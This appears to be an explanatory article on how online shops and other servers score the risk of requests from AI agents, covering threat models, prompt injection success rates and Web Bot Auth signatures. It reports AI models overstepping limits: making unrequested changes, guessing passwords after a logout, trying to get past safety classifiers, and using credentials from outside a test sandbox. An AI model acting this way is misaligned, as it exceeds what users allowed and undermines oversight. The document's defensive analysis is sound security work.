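# Server-side risk scoring of requests from autonomous AI agents

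## What does a server have to decide when an AI agent sends a request?

In server-side risk scoring, the server (the computer that receives a request over a network) estimates how likely the request is to do harm, then accepts it, restricts it, demands further proof or refuses it. Banks and online shops have scored logins and card payments this way for years. They now also receive requests from AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as web clicks or calls to other programs. An agent's operator is the person or company that runs it, and its user is the person it acts for. The operator and user are often different. For example, one technology firm may operate a shopping assistant for millions of users.

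Anyone can send a server a request and claim that it comes from a well-behaved assistant acting with its user's permission. The server's owner therefore has to work out which claims the server can check, what it can measure for itself, and how much risk remains after those checks and measurements.

### Requests, sessions and permissions

Most of this traffic runs over HTTP, the protocol of the web. A client is a program that opens a connection and sends requests, and a server is a program that accepts connections and answers. Each request names a resource, such as a product page, and a method, such as fetching it or submitting data to it. It also carries header fields with further information. HTTP never promised the server much more than that. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, in *HTTP Semantics*, the standard that defines these terms, write that a server need not be aware of a client's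 purpose. They use "user agent" for any program that initiates a request, count light bulbs and bathroom scales among the examples, and add that the term does not imply a human at the controls. (A "user agent" in this old sense has nothing to do with language models.)

HTTP is also stateless, which means that each request can be understood on its own and the protocol keeps no record of earlier ones. A shop that wants to remember its customers between requests has to do so itself. After a login, the server issues a long random string, usually in a cookie, and the browser sends it back with every later request. Requests that carry the same string form a session, and for most purposes the server treats whoever holds the string as the customer.

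Authentication establishes who is calling, for instance by a password or a cookie. Authorisation determines what the caller may do. For example, a customer may change her own delivery address but nobody else's. An agent usually works with a delegated credential, which is a login, session or token that lets it act under the user's permissions. It therefore passes both checks wherever the user would. Ordinary access control has no rule for an action that the account permits but its owner never wanted. Risk scoring is meant to detect some of these actions.

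### Three places where agents turn up

The most familiar setting is a website that an agent visits through a browser. Brent Maynard, a security director at Akamai, which sells bot protection, describes several such consumer assistants. Meta's Muse runs in a virtual machine in Meta's cloud with a built-in browser. Another, Instinct, keeps a permanent cloud desktop and uses the user's stored passwords and payment details. Neither identifies itself as an agent, so the website receives what looks like an ordinary browser session, but with behaviour that suggests automation.

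Suppose a customer of an online shop has given her assistant access to her account. In her logged-in session, the agent opens the page for a pair of shoes, adds a new delivery address, and places the order with the card on file. She may have asked for this because the shoes are a present for her sister. Or the agent may have misunderstood her or read a web page where an attacker had planted instructions, or someone else's program may have taken over her session. In every case the cookie is valid, and the account is allowed to add an address and place an order. Maynard, who sells detection products, says banks in the same position have a real gap because they can't tell whether the user directed an action, and that better detection products will not close it.

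An agent can also skip the web page and call an API, an interface meant for programs, where a request specifies an operation and its parameters. Many agents now do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In MCP, as the overview from the project that maintains it describes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a host application, such as Claude Desktop, creates one client for each server it uses. The client can request a list of the server's tools, each with a name, a description and a schema of the inputs it takes. When the model calls a tool, the host intercepts the call and routes it to the right server, which executes it and returns a result for the model to read. If our shop ran an MCP server, it might offer one tool to change an address and another to place an order.

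AI agents already generate a lot of traffic. In its July 2026 release post, Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. In the same post, Honeycomb, a software-monitoring company, says agents make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. The release also removed protocol-level sessions, so each request is now independent and carries its own protocol version and list of capabilities. The draft Model Context Protocol specification warns servers not to treat an open connection as a continuing conversation, because a client may mix unrelated tasks on it. To keep a history of a caller, a tool server has to build one using the access token or a reference number that the server issues and the agent sends back.

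In the last setting, a company's own agents call its own systems, such as when a finance agent queries the ledger or a support agent issues refunds. Because the company runs both ends, it can give every agent a separate credential and record what each one is for. But there is also more to lose. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) point out in *MCP-in-SoS*, a study of security flaws in the code of MCP servers, that such a server may hold secrets and reach local files and internal APIs. They treat every client as an untrusted requester and the server as the security boundary. They also note that a conventional client makes calls in an order its programmers fixed in advance, whereas an agent chains calls and composes their arguments as it goes. An unusual sequence of calls is therefore weaker evidence of trouble when it comes from an agent than when it comes from a conventional client.

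### What the score triggers

A risk score is a number the server computes for a request or a session to choose a response. The server may allow the request, limit the caller, require a step-up check, or refuse. A limit might mean fewer requests per minute or read-only access. A step-up check is extra proof required before a risky action, such as a confirmation on the customer's phone.

The same score can justify different responses to different actions. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) propose that a service set a required score for each protected operation. In their scheme, a caller who falls short may get a further challenge instead of a refusal. Callers must also pass the ordinary access controls, so a good score never gives them a permission they lack. Maynard similarly advises retailers to leave the catalogue open to agents and score every attempt to check out.

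Practice in 2026 was cruder. By Maynard's account, JPMorgan blocked external agents from customer accounts in October, Bank of America requires a human's approval before money leaves an account, and several banks are moving towards read-only access. He rightly objects that read-only access is a less complete answer than it appears, because many valuable actions, such as changing an address, involve neither reading nor moving money. Retailers mostly monitored AI bots. Akamai found that commerce companies on its network put more than 90% of AI bot activity into a monitor-only category and let about three-quarters of the rest through without restriction. These companies are Akamai's customers, so the figures may not apply to retailers in general.

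### Is it an agent, which agent is it, and is the request harmful?

Products and papers in this area produce scores that look alike but measure different things. Cloudflare's bot score, as Xu and Li describe it, indicates how likely a request is to be automated. Xu and Li want something narrower, evidence that a language model takes part in the interaction by interpreting information, selecting an action or producing a response. Both concern what kind of client sent the request, but only the second is meant to distinguish an agent from a simple script.

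An operator can sign its agent's requests cryptographically to help a server identify the agent. However, that identity does not establish what kind of caller sent a request. Xu and Li observe that a plain script can use an authenticated agent's identity without involving a model, just as a program can log in with a person's password.

The server cannot tell from either answer whether the request is harmful. Neither a script that checks a parcel's status every hour nor a thief who types a stolen password by hand is an agent, but the script does no damage and the thief may empty the account. An attacker can also direct a language model at a shop, and Xu and Li accept that such a caller would pass their test, because the test checks whether a model is present. A legitimate agent can also be hijacked, meaning that it follows instructions an attacker planted in something it read. Such an agent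 can belong to a reputable operator and still send the shoes to the wrong address.

Confusing an agent's kind or identity with its risk of harm can lead to two opposite errors. The first is blocking harmless agents. Maynard reports complaints from shoppers whose agents could not finish a purchase, usually because the shop's anti-bot controls had scored them as automation, not because the shop had decided to exclude that particular agent. Those shops treated a measure of automation as a measure of harm. The second error is allowing an agent because it resembles a known one. Maynard considers this the riskiest policy, because anything that imitates the known agent well enough will also be allowed. Kind and identity still belong among the inputs to a risk score, and the shop can also use them to anticipate an agent's behaviour and to know whom to contact when something goes wrong.

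### What a monitor inside the agent can read

Some safety systems run on the agent's side of the connection, where they can see much more than the server can. One is *RATION* (2026), a framework for controlling agents' tool calls. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to process a price quote and email it to a named recipient, but the quote contains a planted instruction to contact an outside auditor. One component reads the user's request, extracts the permitted recipient and picks a policy that the system has derived from earlier tasks of the same type. A second component checks each proposed call against that policy. It blocks the email to the auditor and later intervenes when the agent exceeds the policy's limit on calls that write or execute something.

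A mail server that scores risk receives only a well-formed request to send a message to an address. The user's instruction, which named somebody else, stays with the agent, as does the model's reasoning, which an operator's monitor might also inspect. This separation is deliberate in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose architecture document lists among its principles that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation, which stays with the host. This protects privacy, since few people would want every shop to read their exchanges with an assistant, but it also means the server can't see the best evidence about intent.

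The agent's monitor could pass its verdict to the server, but the shop did not run the monitor and cannot tell from a line of text whether anybody did. The server also has information that an agent's monitor normally lacks, namely the account's history and everyone else's requests. For example, only the shop could notice that eleven customers added the same new delivery address this morning.

### Four kinds of evidence

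It helps to sort what the server has by who controls it.

| Kind of evidence | Who controls the content | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report: anything the agent states that the server has not verified | The caller | The browser name; a stated purpose; "low risk"; "the user approved this" |
| Verified claim: a statement the server has checked against something the agent cannot forge | Whoever holds the key or device behind the check | A valid signature from the assistant's operator; a confirmation on the customer's phone |
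| Server-recorded signal: a fact the server records itself | The server does the recording, though the caller's choices shape some of it | Source address, connection handshake, time, page requested |
| Client-side signal: data that the server's script gathers on the caller's machine | The caller, who can alter it | Mouse movement, screen size, installed fonts |

Some details in a request look official but are self-reported. Browsers send their name in a header field called User-Agent, and the assistants Maynard describes send a browser's name there too. Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients normally attach a name and version to each request, but the draft MCP specification describes these as self-reported details for display, logging and debugging, and advises against relying on them for security decisions. An agent's rating of its own risk deserves no more trust. MCP servers similarly label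 their own tools as read-only or destructive, and a March 2026 post describes every such label as a hint that a client must treat as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A shop has at least as much reason to be cautious about an agent that calls its own order harmless, because a malicious agent would write the same thing.

"The user approved this" is harder to classify, because it can be a self-report or a verified claim depending on how it reaches the shop. An MCP server can answer a call with a question for the user. In form mode, the agent's own software displays the question and sends back the reply, so the "accept" comes from the same program the shop is unsure it can trust. In URL mode, the customer opens a link and answers on the shop's own page, outside the MCP client. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* then requires the server to verify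 that the person who opens the link is the intended user, for example by comparing the login cookie with the account behind the original request. That is much better evidence, but in our example the agent controls a browser where the customer is already logged in, so it might click "confirm" itself. Asking for confirmation on a separate device that the agent can't control avoids this.

Even a sound, verified claim proves only what it states. For example, a signature from the assistant's operator can show whose agent sent the request, but not whether the customer wanted a new address.

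Server-recorded signals are harder to fake than self-reports, but they don't reliably show who is calling. The server can be confident that a request for the address page arrived at 03:12 from a particular network address, but the caller may have routed it through someone else's machine. Recording a self-report doesn't make it more reliable. If the log shows a browser's name in the User-Agent field, that proves only that the request contained the name.

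People tend to overrate client-side signals, perhaps because they are so numerous and detailed. A page can carry a script that measures the screen, the fonts and the path of the pointer, and sends the results to the server. But the script runs on a machine that the caller controls, so the caller can change it, feed it invented values, or replay values copied from a real person's browser. The caller can also leave the script alone and imitate the behaviour it measures. For their experiments, Xu and Li built bots that posed as people by using native mouse and keyboard input, and others that posed as agents by running inside agent frameworks. They warn that a scripted bot able to reproduce agent-like signals could earn a high score without using a model.

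A server often can't collect browser or page signals from an agent. Xu and Li's survey of access methods shows that a plain HTTP or API client yields only the signals in the request itself, because browser and page signals require a page that runs in a browser. A missing measurement may therefore mean that the caller is evading detection or just that it isn't using a browser.

Even accurate measurements may not help the server. OpenAI's assistant Dots signs its requests when it works from the cloud, but Maynard quotes OpenAI's advice that customers ask the assistant to try their own connected computer if a website blocks its cloud browser. Requests from that computer carry no signature. In the shop example, the script would then correctly report the customer's screen, fonts and usual time zone while the agent typed in the new address.

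## Who or what could make the request dangerous?

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, what that party controls and what it wants. The shop needs several threat models because the order for shoes with a new delivery address can go wrong in at least six ways, and evidence that rules out one may not rule out another. For example, a valid signature from the assistant's operator rules out an impostor, but a hijacked agent's requests also carry a valid signature.

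### When the caller is the attacker

A hostile operator runs the agent himself. He picks the model, writes its instructions, and controls the browser, the machine and the network route to the shop, so he can set every self-report and client-side signal to whatever he likes. He may want to test stolen card numbers, buy up a limited edition or collect refunds for goods he keeps. He can open an ordinary account without lying about who he is, and his first order then looks like any other new customer's, with a card and an address the shop has never seen. But he can't change the shop's record of what he did and when, or the bank's response when the shop charges the card.

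The shop can't count on the language model to refuse a hostile operator, because the operator is free to choose a model that complies. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for attacking agents in simulated settings, includes tests in which the user gives the malicious instruction directly. In the browser tests, most models refused and the overall success rate was low, but in one category of harm the rate reached 100% for the weakest model.

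An impostor has the same control over his own equipment and copies a well-known agent to get the treatment the shop reserves for it. He can copy the agent's name and, with more work, the technical features of its browser, but he can't produce its operator's signature without the operator's key. His order may differ from a real one only in lacking the signature or coming from a network the operator doesn't use. A missing signature is weak evidence of an impostor, though, if the genuine agent sometimes sends unsigned requests, as OpenAI's Dots does from a customer's own computer.

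A thief with a customer's stolen password, cookie or token passes authentication and wants whatever he can get from the account, such as goods charged to the saved card. He usually doesn't have the customer's phone, and he can't change her purchase history. To the shop, his visit would look like a familiar account on an unfamiliar network and browser, followed by a new address and an order.

When a customer first gives an AI assistant access to her account, the shop sees the same pattern as when a thief takes it over. In both cases, the account is suddenly used from a cloud provider's network, in a browser she has never used. Before agents, a sudden change of machine was decent evidence of theft. Now it may only mean that she has delegated her shopping, and the shop may need her to confirm on her phone to tell the difference.

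### The confused deputy

A hijacked agent is a different sort of problem, one that computer security named the "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

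The compiler's code had been correct when its programmers wrote it, and users were supposed to be able to name an output file. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user's permissions and its own licence. The compiler could not indicate which one it was relying on when it opened a file. A confused deputy is a program like this, with real authority that someone else tricks it into misusing. More checks on file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have good reason to write to it. The system's rule for opening a file had fourteen "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote it out.

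In our example, the agent is in the compiler's position and the shop is in the operating system's. The agent holds the customer's authority to place orders, and it also reads text that strangers wrote. The request that reaches the shop combines a delivery address from an attacker's text with the permission from the customer's cookie, and nothing in it shows that they came from different people. A researcher at the security vendor Ox Security makes the same point in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*: "The agent already has the permissions it needs."

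Better identification helps against impostors, who lack a key, and thieves, who lack the phone. It does little against someone who hijacks an agent, because everything the shop can verify about the caller is true and describes the victim. The shop can ban a hostile operator once it has caught him, but a hijacker doesn't have to contact the shop. Suspending the account punishes the customer and leaves the planted text in place for the next agent.

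Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and authorises its holder to use it. The system would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would have given it one for the output file. A user with no capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler. In the shop, the customer would give the agent a token that is good for one pair of shoes sent to one address. If planted text then named another address, the agent would have no token for it. But the customer would have to settle these details in advance, which people use agents partly to avoid.

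Without such tokens, the shop has to rely on the action itself and the account's history. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) tested a detector that monitors an agent's tool calls, partly by comparing account numbers, email domains and web addresses with approved lists. With GPT-4o-mini, an older model, this comparison raised 120 alarms over 512 attack runs, while decoy tools that no legitimate task needs raised 15. The detector raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs, but these were simulated, so the experimenters could list every legitimate value. A shop could similarly compare a new address with the customer's earlier ones, but this would also flag gifts sent to an address the customer hasn't used before.

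A confirmation on the customer's phone helps if it shows the address. She wants to buy the shoes, so she'll approve a message that mentions only the purchase.

### How often does prompt injection succeed?

People plant such instructions on real websites. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test set for injection detectors, includes 32,187 page pairs based on injections that appeared on live web pages between September 2025 and September 2026. Some planted text may well be on the shop's own site, in a review or a seller's product description. This is the only version of the attack in which the shop stores the attacker's instruction and can search for it.

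The usual measure of how often agents obey planted instructions is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a benchmark built with the testing firm Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and other developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The attacks came from a public competition, and Anthropic kept them because they worked across several models.

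A single attack attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With fifteen attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public endpoints, which may have had such safeguards. Anthropic was comparing its own models with its competitors', although outsiders wrote the attacks. In September 2026, Anthropic called the newer Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the same benchmark.

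If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured rate is 20%, which suggests that successes cluster, with some scenarios fairly easy to attack and others nearly immune. For the shop, the single-attempt rate is probably more useful, because a planted review gets roughly one attempt at each agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the review, a rate of 0.2% gives 20 hijacked agents and a rate of 3.1% gives 310. An amateur's review would hijack fewer, because the benchmark contains attacks picked for their strength.

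Other tests give very different numbers, even for the same model. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that handwritten browser attacks failed in all 16 valid episodes against GPT-5.4 and all 16 against Claude Sonnet 4.6. But *RATION* reports that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 38.7% of the time on average, without added defences, on DTap, where an automated attacker composes the injections. Opus 5 also looks weaker in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which plants attacks in long office tasks. Attacks there succeeded 10.0% of the time against Opus 5, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 2.4% against Gemini 4 Carbon and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. PromptArmor is a security vendor and designed the benchmark to contain attacks that still work on the newest models, so its figures are better for ranking models than for predicting how often attacks would succeed in a shop.

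*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks, with 56 kinds of attack planted in the files and program output the models would read. Without defences, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, and between 3.2% and 41.9% depending on the model. The set included several small or old models and none of the flagships of autumn 2026. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs, so agents that resisted mostly carried on with their task. A server would therefore rarely see any sign that an agent had met an attack and ignored it.

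An attack's success also depends on where the attacker plants the text. In *LivePI* (2026), instructions in a group chat succeeded against all five models, while those in emails succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time.

Anthropic's browser tests show how much the risk of a hijack depends on the software around the model. Professional attackers got ten attempts in each of 129 environments. Without safeguards, they succeeded in 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5 (both with extended thinking). With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which screen what the agent reads and block dangerous actions, the attackers never succeeded against either model. So even if the shop knew which company had made the model, the risk of a hijack could range from near zero to almost a third per attempt in this test. The shop usually can't tell which model is running or whether its safeguards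 are on.

### An agent that does more than its user asked

A request can be dangerous even without an attacker. Suppose a customer asks her AI assistant to find shoes in her sister's size, and it also buys them. The operator is honest, the credential is valid, and nobody planted malicious instructions. If the order goes to an address already on file, it is identical to one she wanted.

Anthropic found a good deal of this behaviour when it reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes for Opus 5. The model often added fixes, tests and files that nobody had requested, especially in coding tasks. In one episode, a user asked it to explain some code. The model noticed a bug, considered whether to ask first, and then changed the code anyway. It disclosed the change and offered to undo it, but such an offer is less useful to a shop that has already shipped an order than to a programmer.

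Agents also sometimes work around barriers. Anthropic's internal monitoring detected attempts by Opus 5 to get past safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. During one evaluation, an early version was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. The service's log would show the same run of failed logins if a thief were guessing. An agent that exceeds its instructions without hitting a barrier would not leave these failed logins in the log.

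The rate of such behaviour can change quickly between models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything else. An agent could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than its predecessors that it was being tested, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

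### Many agents or accounts acting together

An attacker with a thousand accounts can make each one look harmless by having it buy only one pair of limited-edition shoes, try two stolen cards or redeem one voucher. Limits on each caller don't stop him, because he controls all the accounts and can rent network addresses for them. But the accounts usually have to share something, such as a delivery address, a set of cards or a target, and the shop can count how often it appears across its whole business.

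RATION gives an example that also applies here, in which a planted log entry makes an agent repeatedly restart a service it has permission to restart, until nobody can use the service. A limit on each agent's restarts would catch this if one agent made them all, but if fifty agents restart the service once each, only a count of restarts on the service itself will reveal the problem.

The attacker doesn't have to own the accounts. One planted review could send the agents of eleven unrelated customers to the same new address, even though those agents have had no contact with each other. But a popular assistant may also send thousands of nearly identical, harmless orders from one cloud network in the minute a sale opens, so the shop shouldn't treat similarity alone as a sign of conspiracy.

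The table sets out all six threats for the shop. They can overlap, since a thief may also pose as a well-known agent.

| Threat | What the adversary controls | What it wants | Evidence that stays reliable | How the shoe order differs from an ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile operator | The whole client: model, instructions, browser, machine | Fraud, bulk buying, copied data | The shop's record of actions; the bank's response | New account, card and address; otherwise like a first purchase |
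| Impostor | His own client, made to resemble a known agent | The trust the shop gives that agent | A signature he cannot forge | Missing or invalid signature, or the wrong network |
| Thief with a delegated credential | His own client and the customer's login, cookie or token | Goods, money or data from the account | Account history; confirmation on the customer's phone | Sudden change of network and browser, as when a customer first uses an agent |
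| Hijacked agent | Only some text the agent reads | Use of the customer's authority | Details of the action; account history; a phone confirmation that displays them | Correct agent, customer and cookie; possibly an unusual address |
| Agent that exceeds its instructions | No adversary; the agent misjudges its task | Usually to finish the task | The record of actions; the customer's answer if the shop asks her | Often no difference |
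| Many agents or accounts together | Many accounts, or one text that many agents read | Scale, without tripping limits on each caller | Counts across accounts, addresses, cards and targets | Each order looks normal; the group shares an address or a card |

### What published threat models leave out

No single line of research covers the whole table. Fingerprinting studies mostly deal with the top of it. Their adversary is a program that pretends to be a person or another program, and they measure how often a detector recognises it. Xu and Li's experiments, for example, use bots posing as people and as agents. This approach suits a shop that wants to keep out all automation. Once the shop admits agents, the detector correctly labels both an assistant buying a present and one following instructions in a planted review as agents, so the label doesn't distinguish between them.

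Most papers on agent security assume that the user's request is trustworthy and that the danger comes from data the agent reads. Rassul and Rashid, who state their assumptions more clearly than most, describe an attacker who can hide instructions in any of that data but can't change the user's task, the agent's code or its system prompt (the standing instructions from its developer). The attacker may know about the traps but can't see or alter them directly. RATION similarly treats the user's request and the agent's configuration as trusted, and web pages, files and tool output as untrusted.

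That position makes sense for someone who builds an agent, because the user is the person to protect. It leaves out hostile operators, impostors and thieves, who either give the agent its instructions or replace it. It also assumes that the defender can compare the agent's actions with the user's request, which the shop never receives. DTap is a partial exception because it also tests malicious users. CHeaT is another because, as Rassul and Rashid describe it, it places traps in a network to catch agents that attack the network. But these traps catch agents that look for secrets, and an agent that only places an order has no reason to touch one.

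Kumar and colleagues do consider the threat from the server's perspective. Their attacker manipulates an agent into calling a server's tools in ways that exploit flaws in the code and leak sensitive information. They exclude the effect of prompt injection on the model's reasoning, so they don't cover an order that the customer never wanted but a flawless server executes correctly. They examine whether the server itself is sound, which the other threat models assume.

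### The server's own logs, clock, keys and data

Everything in the table's evidence column depends on the shop's own systems. Kumar and colleagues ran automated code analysis on 222 public MCP servers and found at least one known type of weakness in 191 of them (86%). The analysis did not run the code, so some of those weaknesses may be impossible to exploit. But an attacker who took over a server could alter the records that a risk score relies on.

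A shop that scores requests relies on four assumptions. The first is that its logs are complete and callers can't edit them. Even without a break-in, a caller may be able to forge an entry by putting a line break in the delivery name, if the logging code copies customers' text unfiltered. Keeping the logs on a separate machine, where the web server can add entries but not delete them, removes much of the risk.

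The shop's clocks also have to be right. If a clock runs ten minutes slow, the shop will accept login tokens for ten minutes after they expire. If the clocks on two machines differ, the log may show an order before the address change that actually preceded it, and a rule that looks for orders placed soon after an address change will miss it.

The shop's secret keys must also not have leaked. Someone who copies the key it uses to sign login tokens can make a valid token for any customer. The shop must also protect the list of public keys it uses to recognise known agents. The list isn't secret, but an impostor who can add his own key to it will pass every signature check.

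Finally, the data behind the score has to describe the customer and not the attacker. This is the hardest of the four to guarantee, because an attacker can corrupt an account's history through ordinary use. A thief can add his address to the account, wait two months without ordering anything, and then send the shoes there when the address is no longer new to the account.

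## Which of the agent's claims can the server verify?

An agent that orders shoes makes as many as three claims: that it belongs to a particular operator, that a customer gave it access to her account, and that she wants this order. The shop can check each claim to some extent. The operator's identity is the easiest to check, but it matters most whether the customer wants the order.

### Names and network addresses

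The simplest check is to look for a known name in the User-Agent field. For example, OpenAI's software sends the name ChatGPT-User when it fetches a page during a chat, but anyone can write a script that sends the same name. Fingerprint, a company that sells visitor identification, reports that scrapers do this because website owners are reluctant to block a real assistant. It also cites a warning from the security firm Radware about bots that pose as agents from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Radware rated several leading providers' identification "trivial to spoof" because they published no IP address ranges, so websites could check only the name.

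The User-Agent field is an unreliable way to identify an agent, even when the operator is honest. Websites use the field to decide how to display a page, so an agent built on the Chromium browser may have to identify itself as Chromium to get a page that works. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft standard for a better method of identification, makes this point.

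Some operators publish the network addresses their agents use, and the server can compare a request's source address with the list. A caller can't easily fake this address, because the server sends its replies there and the caller needs them to complete the connection.

Another check uses DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. The shop looks up the name attached to the source address and gets, say, agent7.assistant.example. It then looks up that name to check that the name leads back to the same address. The second lookup is necessary because whoever controls a block of addresses can attach any name to them, including somebody else's, but only the owner of assistant.example decides which addresses its names lead to.

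These checks establish which network a request came from, but not always who sent it. Many agents run on rented cloud machines. Meunier and Major point out that the cloud company lists such a machine's address as its own, the agent's operator lists it again, and little ties the operator's list to the firm renting the machine. An operator could buy its own addresses, but that is slow and expensive, and the addresses may have a bad reputation from earlier use. Akamai's recommendation to use at least two factors to identify a known bot is sensible but doesn't solve this problem.

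### How Web Bot Auth works

In Web Bot Auth, the method in Meunier and Major's draft, the operator signs requests with a private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. The method builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a general standard for signing parts of a web request.

Suppose the assistant's operator owns assistant.example. The operator publishes its public key in a file called the key directory, at a fixed path on that site. When the agent requests the shoe page, it writes out the parts of the request it will sign, one per line, and signs the resulting text. The text must include the location of the key directory and either the shop's domain name or the full address of the page. It also includes the time of signing, an expiry time, an identifier for the key and a tag that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth.

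The agent sends all this in three header fields. Signature contains the signature itself, Signature-Input lists what it covers, and Signature-Agent gives the site that publishes the key. The shop then checks the request as follows:

1. It reads the three fields and may reject the request if it can't make sense of them.
2. It looks for a public key with the right identifier from the right site. If it has no stored copy, it downloads the key directory over an encrypted connection, which confirms that the file really came from assistant.example.
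3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature with the public key. If someone changed a signed part along the way, the check fails.
4. It confirms that the signature hasn't expired.

If the shop stores keys by their identifiers alone in step 2, an impostor can deceive it. He first sends a request that correctly names his own site, so the shop stores his key. He then signs a second request with the same key but names assistant.example. The shop finds the key, accepts the signature and attributes the request to the real assistant. Meunier and Major therefore require the shop to store each key together with the address that published it. They note that the real operator could neither detect nor stop this attack, because the shop never contacts the operator's directory.

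Step 2 also makes the shop's server visit an address that a stranger chose. An attacker could supply an address that leads to a machine inside the shop's network or to an enormous file. The draft advises servers to refuse private addresses and to limit the size and duration of each download.

### Copied signatures

Someone who obtains a signed request, perhaps from a badly protected log, can send it again, which is called a replay. The expiry time limits how long the copy works, and the draft recommends no more than 24 hours. How the sender can use the copy in that time depends on how much of the request the agent signed.

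| What the signature covers | What someone with a copy can do before it expires |
|---|---|
| The shop's domain name (the required minimum) | Send the shop any request at all |
| Also the method and path | Send different data to the same page, such as an order with another delivery address |
| Also a digest of the request's body, a short code that changes if the contents change | Repeat the same order |
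| Also a nonce that the shop checks | Nothing, once the shop has received the original |

A signature that covers only the required minimum is too weak for a shop that takes orders. A signature that an agent created to view a shoe page would also be valid on a request to change an address. An attacker who reused it would also need the customer's cookie or token, but he would have that if he had copied the whole request. Meunier and Major don't require agents to sign the request body, since most automated traffic only fetches pages. A shop can refuse a request and ask for a new signature that covers more of it.

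A nonce is a random value that the agent uses only once and includes in the signature. The shop records each nonce and rejects any later request that repeats it. It only needs to keep a nonce until the signature expires, so shorter expiry times mean shorter lists. If the shop has more than one server, they must all share one list, and each must check and update it in a single step. Otherwise two copies of a request could reach different servers at the same moment and both be accepted. The draft leaves nonces optional and refers to RFC 9421 for the details.

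Anyone who steals the operator's private key can sign new requests. The draft has no way to revoke a key. The operator can remove it from the directory, but shops with a stored copy of the directory will accept the key until that copy expires. The draft's example directory allows shops to keep a copy for a day.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published at assistant.example signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. A hostile operator can register a domain, publish a key and sign everything correctly, then register another domain if the shop blocks the first. The protocol is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

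An honest operator's agent can send requests with valid signatures even when its customer is dishonest or the agent has been hijacked. Akamai warns that scalpers could exploit a shop's trust in an authenticated agent by using it to buy several products in a sale through various accounts.

The agent can add a header that states its purpose and sign that too. The shop would then know which operator's agent made the statement, but for risk scoring the purpose would still be a self-report, because the signature gives the shop no more reason to believe it.

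The check can also fail even when a request is genuine. Meunier and Major want servers to distinguish between verified, invalid and unverified requests. A request is unverified if, for example, the shop has no stored key and can't reach the operator's directory. During a directory outage, a shop that treated unverified requests as forged might block every request from that operator's assistant.

According to Fingerprint, a server can learn nothing about the sender from an unsigned request. But if a caller claims to be ChatGPT and the checks don't support it, Fingerprint considers that a strong sign of abuse and says customers use it to block callers or demand further proof. That seems reasonable as long as the agent's operator publishes enough information for the server to check the claim.

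### Which agents sign?

RFC 9421 is a finished standard, but Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group's draft of 1 September 2026 expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. According to *web-bot-auth*, an online explainer, the group's specifications were due by 30 April 2026, so the group is running late.

ChatGPT Work's cloud browser already signs its requests, and chatgpt.com publishes the keys, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which protect or host websites, check these signatures automatically. Help Net Security's *Fingerprint enables enterprises to tell trusted AI agents apart from bots* lists OpenAI, AWS AgentCore, Browserbase, Manus and Anchor Browser in Fingerprint's programme for recognising authorised agents. Fingerprint claims "100% certainty"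 for the programme. A signature could justify great confidence about who holds the key, but not about what the agent will do.

Signing is voluntary, and Maynard reports that Muse and Instinct don't sign their requests. A shop might still detect them by their fingerprints, the technical features of their browsers. Amazon cut Muse off from its store on 20 September, saying that the agent didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. There seems to be no public figure for the share of agent traffic that is signed.

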